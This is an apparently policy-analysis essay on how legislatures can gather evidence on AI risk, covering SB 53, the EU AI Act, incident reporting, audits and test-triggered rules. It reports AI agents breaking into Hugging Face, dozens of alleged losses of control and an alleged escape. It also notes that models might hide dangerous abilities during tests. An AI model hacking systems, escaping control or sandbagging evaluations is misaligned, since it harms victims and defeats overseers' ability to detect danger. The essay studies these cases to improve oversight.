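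A legislature could also apply the logic of if-then commitments by passing a cap in advance that takes effect only after a specified test result. Most of the burden on society would come only if the danger appeared, and the government would not lose two years writing a law at that point. The trigger would be the weak part, because a model that recognizes the test might hide a dangerous ability, and a company whose next product depends on the result would have a strong reason not to search for it thoroughly.

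## Laws designed to collect the missing evidence

A legislature that wants evidence before it restricts AI can start by requiring companies to produce some. Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for such laws, all of which are process rules.

| Kind of duty | Objectives | What the information is about |
|---|---|---|
| Public expertise | Set up a government institute to study AI risks and test models | Every link from compute to harm |
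| Registration | Register frontier models, including unreleased ones; state each model's scale and intended uses; report computing resources, suppliers and the location of clusters | Compute |
| Testing | Assess risks internally; have an independent party assess them too | Capability |
| Safeguards | Document plans to reduce risks, security measures and shutdown procedures | Defenses |
| Monitoring | Track use and effects after release; report serious incidents; label AI-generated content | Access, attempts and harm |
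| Scrutiny | Give authorities the full documents and the public redacted ones; let courts compare developers' documents; protect whistleblowers | Whether the other information is true |

The duties in the last row determine how far anyone can trust the rest. A developer that writes its own risk assessment may leave out whatever looks bad. Casper and colleagues expect developers to be more careful if a court can compare their documents with those of their competitors, because a company that tested less than the others would struggle to defend itself after an accident.

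They also scored seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

No jurisdiction fully met the objectives on independent risk assessment or compute reporting, and none let courts compare developers' documents. The scores count written duties. The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models did not begin until six months later, so its score does not measure what European officials learned. The comparison also leaves out the American states, which have since passed the main US laws on frontier models.

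The list includes little about outside researchers. Developers would have to document any "safe harbor" they offer, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Other researchers want the law to provide a safe harbor. Many developers' terms of service forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection. Test results would also be easier to interpret if developers had to state how long the testers had, who paid them and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results.

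### What the laws now collect

| Law | What companies must provide | Who sees it | What it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | Capability and safeguards |
| California SB 53 | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Risk of accidents |
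| California SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Cal OES, with anonymized totals for the public from 2027 | Harm |
| EU AI Act | Notice of crossing the threshold, technical documentation, test results, serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission | Compute, capability and harm |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports much like California's | The public and the state | Capability, safeguards and harm |

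Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists what else they must publish, including their security for unreleased models and their measures to reduce the risks. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments with each new model. Researchers can compare the companies' thresholds, but each company chooses its own tests, so the assessment results may not be comparable.

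California's law doesn't require the published reports to state a model's training compute. Readers can infer that a frontier model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because the law defines the term that way, but they can't tell whether it used 1.1 × 10^26 or 10^27. California uses compute to decide which companies must produce evidence, but doesn't collect the figures needed to check whether compute was a good way to choose them.

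The European Union does collect such figures. A provider must notify the Commission when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, and its technical documentation must cover the compute used in training. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission has been able to enforce requests for this information with fines since August 2026. A good test of the threshold would be for the Commission to match compute, test results and serious incidents for every model it oversees. Most of the documents are confidential, so outsiders would learn the result only if the Commission published it.

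New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Illinois has a similar law, with audits starting in 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does. Such laws are easy to comply with, but companies would have produced most of the information anyway. The main benefit is that companies can't quietly stop producing it.

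### Incidents that nobody had to report

Of all these duties, California's incident reports seemed the most likely to produce data on actual harm. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarizes. It covers four kinds of event:

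- unauthorized access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
- loss of control that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

Nobody reported an injury from the attack on Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Deception was the only remaining ground for requiring a report, and the statute counts it only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. When Newsom signed the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems" as examples of what companies would have to report, and the attack was both.

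If none of OpenAI's 80 or so alleged losses of control injured anyone or met the test for deception, the law did not require OpenAI to report them. The first annual summary, due in 2027, could then show few or no incidents even if one company had dozens that year. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains how companies and the public can file reports, but gives no counts.

A broader definition would also make trends easier to detect. Suppose a law records 80 incidents in one year. If the incidents are independent, a drop to 56 the next year would be just large enough to be statistically significant. If the law records only four, even a drop to zero could be due to chance. When the underlying rate hasn't changed and four incidents occur over two years, all four will happen in the first year one time in 16.

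The reports contain little that a researcher could use. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't require the model's name, its training compute, the safeguards in place or the cost of the damage. Adding these details would take a developer little time and would let the state connect incidents to compute.

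Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. If one company detects 90% of its 50 losses of control and another detects 20% of its 100, the first reports 45 and the second reports 20, so the less safe company looks safer. To compare them, a regulator would need to know how many hours each company's agents ran and how much of that time somebody was monitoring them.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations would expand incident reporting, shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours, and require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,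 Anthropic releases*. SB 53 doesn't collect that compute figure, and its threshold uses a different one.

### Checking what companies report

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold.

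The best count of losses of control so far has come from the Attorney General's investigation of OpenAI. Investigations are a poor substitute for routine reporting because they usually begin after something has gone wrong. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

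Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out, but SB 53 protects only some of them. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees.

Two California laws from September 2026 prepare for more routine checks by auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state must publish its criteria for the independent organizations by May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). An auditor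 with enough access could repeat a company's capability tests and compare its incident reports with its computer logs.

Auditors who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to criticize them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. The November recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. This would weaken the pressure, although an auditor might still hope to work for the company later.

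*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but says California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face supports both recommendations.

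### What the reports would still miss

Even complete and honest reports would not measure counterfactual uplift, because a developer cannot see what people would have done without its model. To measure it, governments could fund the same uplift trial every year. One group would have only the internet, one would have the newest models, and one would use the same open-weight model each year. If the third group did better in 2028 than in 2027, researchers would know that something other than the model had changed, such as the participants' skill.

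When a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, the developer has no record of it. A victimization survey could find some of these crimes, including ones never reported, because interviewers ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims. Adding questions about cloned voices or faked videos would cost little. If 0.5% of adults suffered a fraud in which they noticed AI, a survey of 30,000 adults would find about 150 cases, enough to detect a rise of about a quarter from one year to the next. But victims rarely know whether a model wrote an email, and the number who notice AI could fall simply because the fakes improve.

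Data on developers below a threshold are also missing, which makes the threshold hard to test. If a regulator receives data only on models above 10^26 FLOP, it may find that some of them are harmless, but it won't find dangerous models below the threshold.

A regulator could solve this by setting a much lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for a very light reporting duty. Developers would submit only a model's training compute and its results on a few standard tests, run with a fixed token limit. The regulator could add any known incidents and how much the model is used. Researchers wouldn't need company names, but each record would need a code linking the figures for one model, because anonymized totals like California's don't show which figures belong together.

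Such a file would need to cover a fair number of models. If the true correlation between compute and incident rates were 0.6, researchers would need about 20 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and if it were 0.4, they would need about 47. Only two models were above the American threshold in April 2025, so they would have provided almost no statistical evidence about it.

### Rules that start when a condition is met

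A legislature can also write an if-then commitment into law, so that a stricter duty begins when a stated event occurs or a model reaches a stated test result. A compute threshold is a simple example, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as a trigger for further scrutiny. A test result comes later but measures the danger more directly than compute does.

A precise test condition is easy to apply but can misclassify models. Suppose a law requires stronger security for any model that completes a simulated network attack in at least five of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would trigger the rule 37% of the time by luck, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger it 17% of the time. If the developer could do the ten-run test five times and submit only the lowest score, the second model would avoid the rule 60% of the time, so the law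 would have to count every test.

More runs would mostly remove the effect of luck. With 100 runs and a limit of 50 successes, each kind of error would occur less than 3% of the time, and the test would cost about $8,500 at the $85 a run that AISI estimated for Claude Opus. But the law would also have to specify the token limit, which can determine whether a model succeeds. And a precise rule based on a network without defenders would soon cover many models while revealing little about attacks on defended networks.

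The alternative is a broad condition that somebody has to interpret. California's November recommendations would let officials halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger passes and investigate afterward. A broad condition can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but a company can't know in advance what will trigger it, and a court may disagree with officials about whether the evidence is compelling.

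The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts who advised on them, had signed the 2024 proposal that highly committal policy should require strong evidence. A halt order fits that principle, since it requires evidence about a particular model. A cap is harder to judge, because whether it fits depends on what officials would have to show before imposing it.

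Either kind of condition works only if somebody notices in time. The agents' activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK, and ended on July 13. OpenAI did not come forward until July 21. A state power to halt the model would have prevented nothing, because officials would have had no reason to use it. In the alleged escape of September 20, an automatic stop could have helped, but an order from California officials would probably have come too late.

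### Appraising a rule before it passes

Legislators can estimate a rule's effects beforehand with cost-benefit calculations, pilot programs and surveys of experts. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method that uses language models. They tested it on three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

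1. A language model writes short stories in which the harm occurs in the United States about five years from now.
2. Members of the public suggest measures against it, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI, and rate how much they want each one. The researchers estimate the costs.
3. A language model rewrites the stories as if some of the measures were in force.
4. A model that imitates human ratings scores how severe and widespread the harm is before and after the rewriting.
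5. A search program combines the sets of measures that scored well and repeats the process. For political manipulation, the 31 suggested measures allow more than two billion combinations.

When harm reduction, cost and public support counted equally, the program typically chose one or two measures, which lowered the severity score by 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm reduction counted, it chose 11 on average and lowered the score by 1.76 points. Each run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180. The method could therefore help a legislature narrow a long list of proposals before it pays for a real study.

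The scores can't show whether a measure would work because, as Barnett and colleagues say, they reflect the perceived harm in a story, not actual harm. Individual human raters hardly agreed with each other. Their reliability averaged 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The rating model tracked people's average severity scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, but this shows only that it can imitate average opinion.

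The rewriting step is a more basic weakness, because how well each measure appears to work depends on what the language model writes in the new story. If every company obeys in the story, every measure will look effective. For a cap on training compute, the model would have to make up how many developers evade the cap and whether smaller models cause the same harm, which are the facts in dispute.

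Legislators could check each law more usefully by publishing a prediction with it. If SB 53's drafters had stated how many incidents they expected companies to report in the first year, a count near zero would have been a sign that the law's definition of an incident was too narrow.
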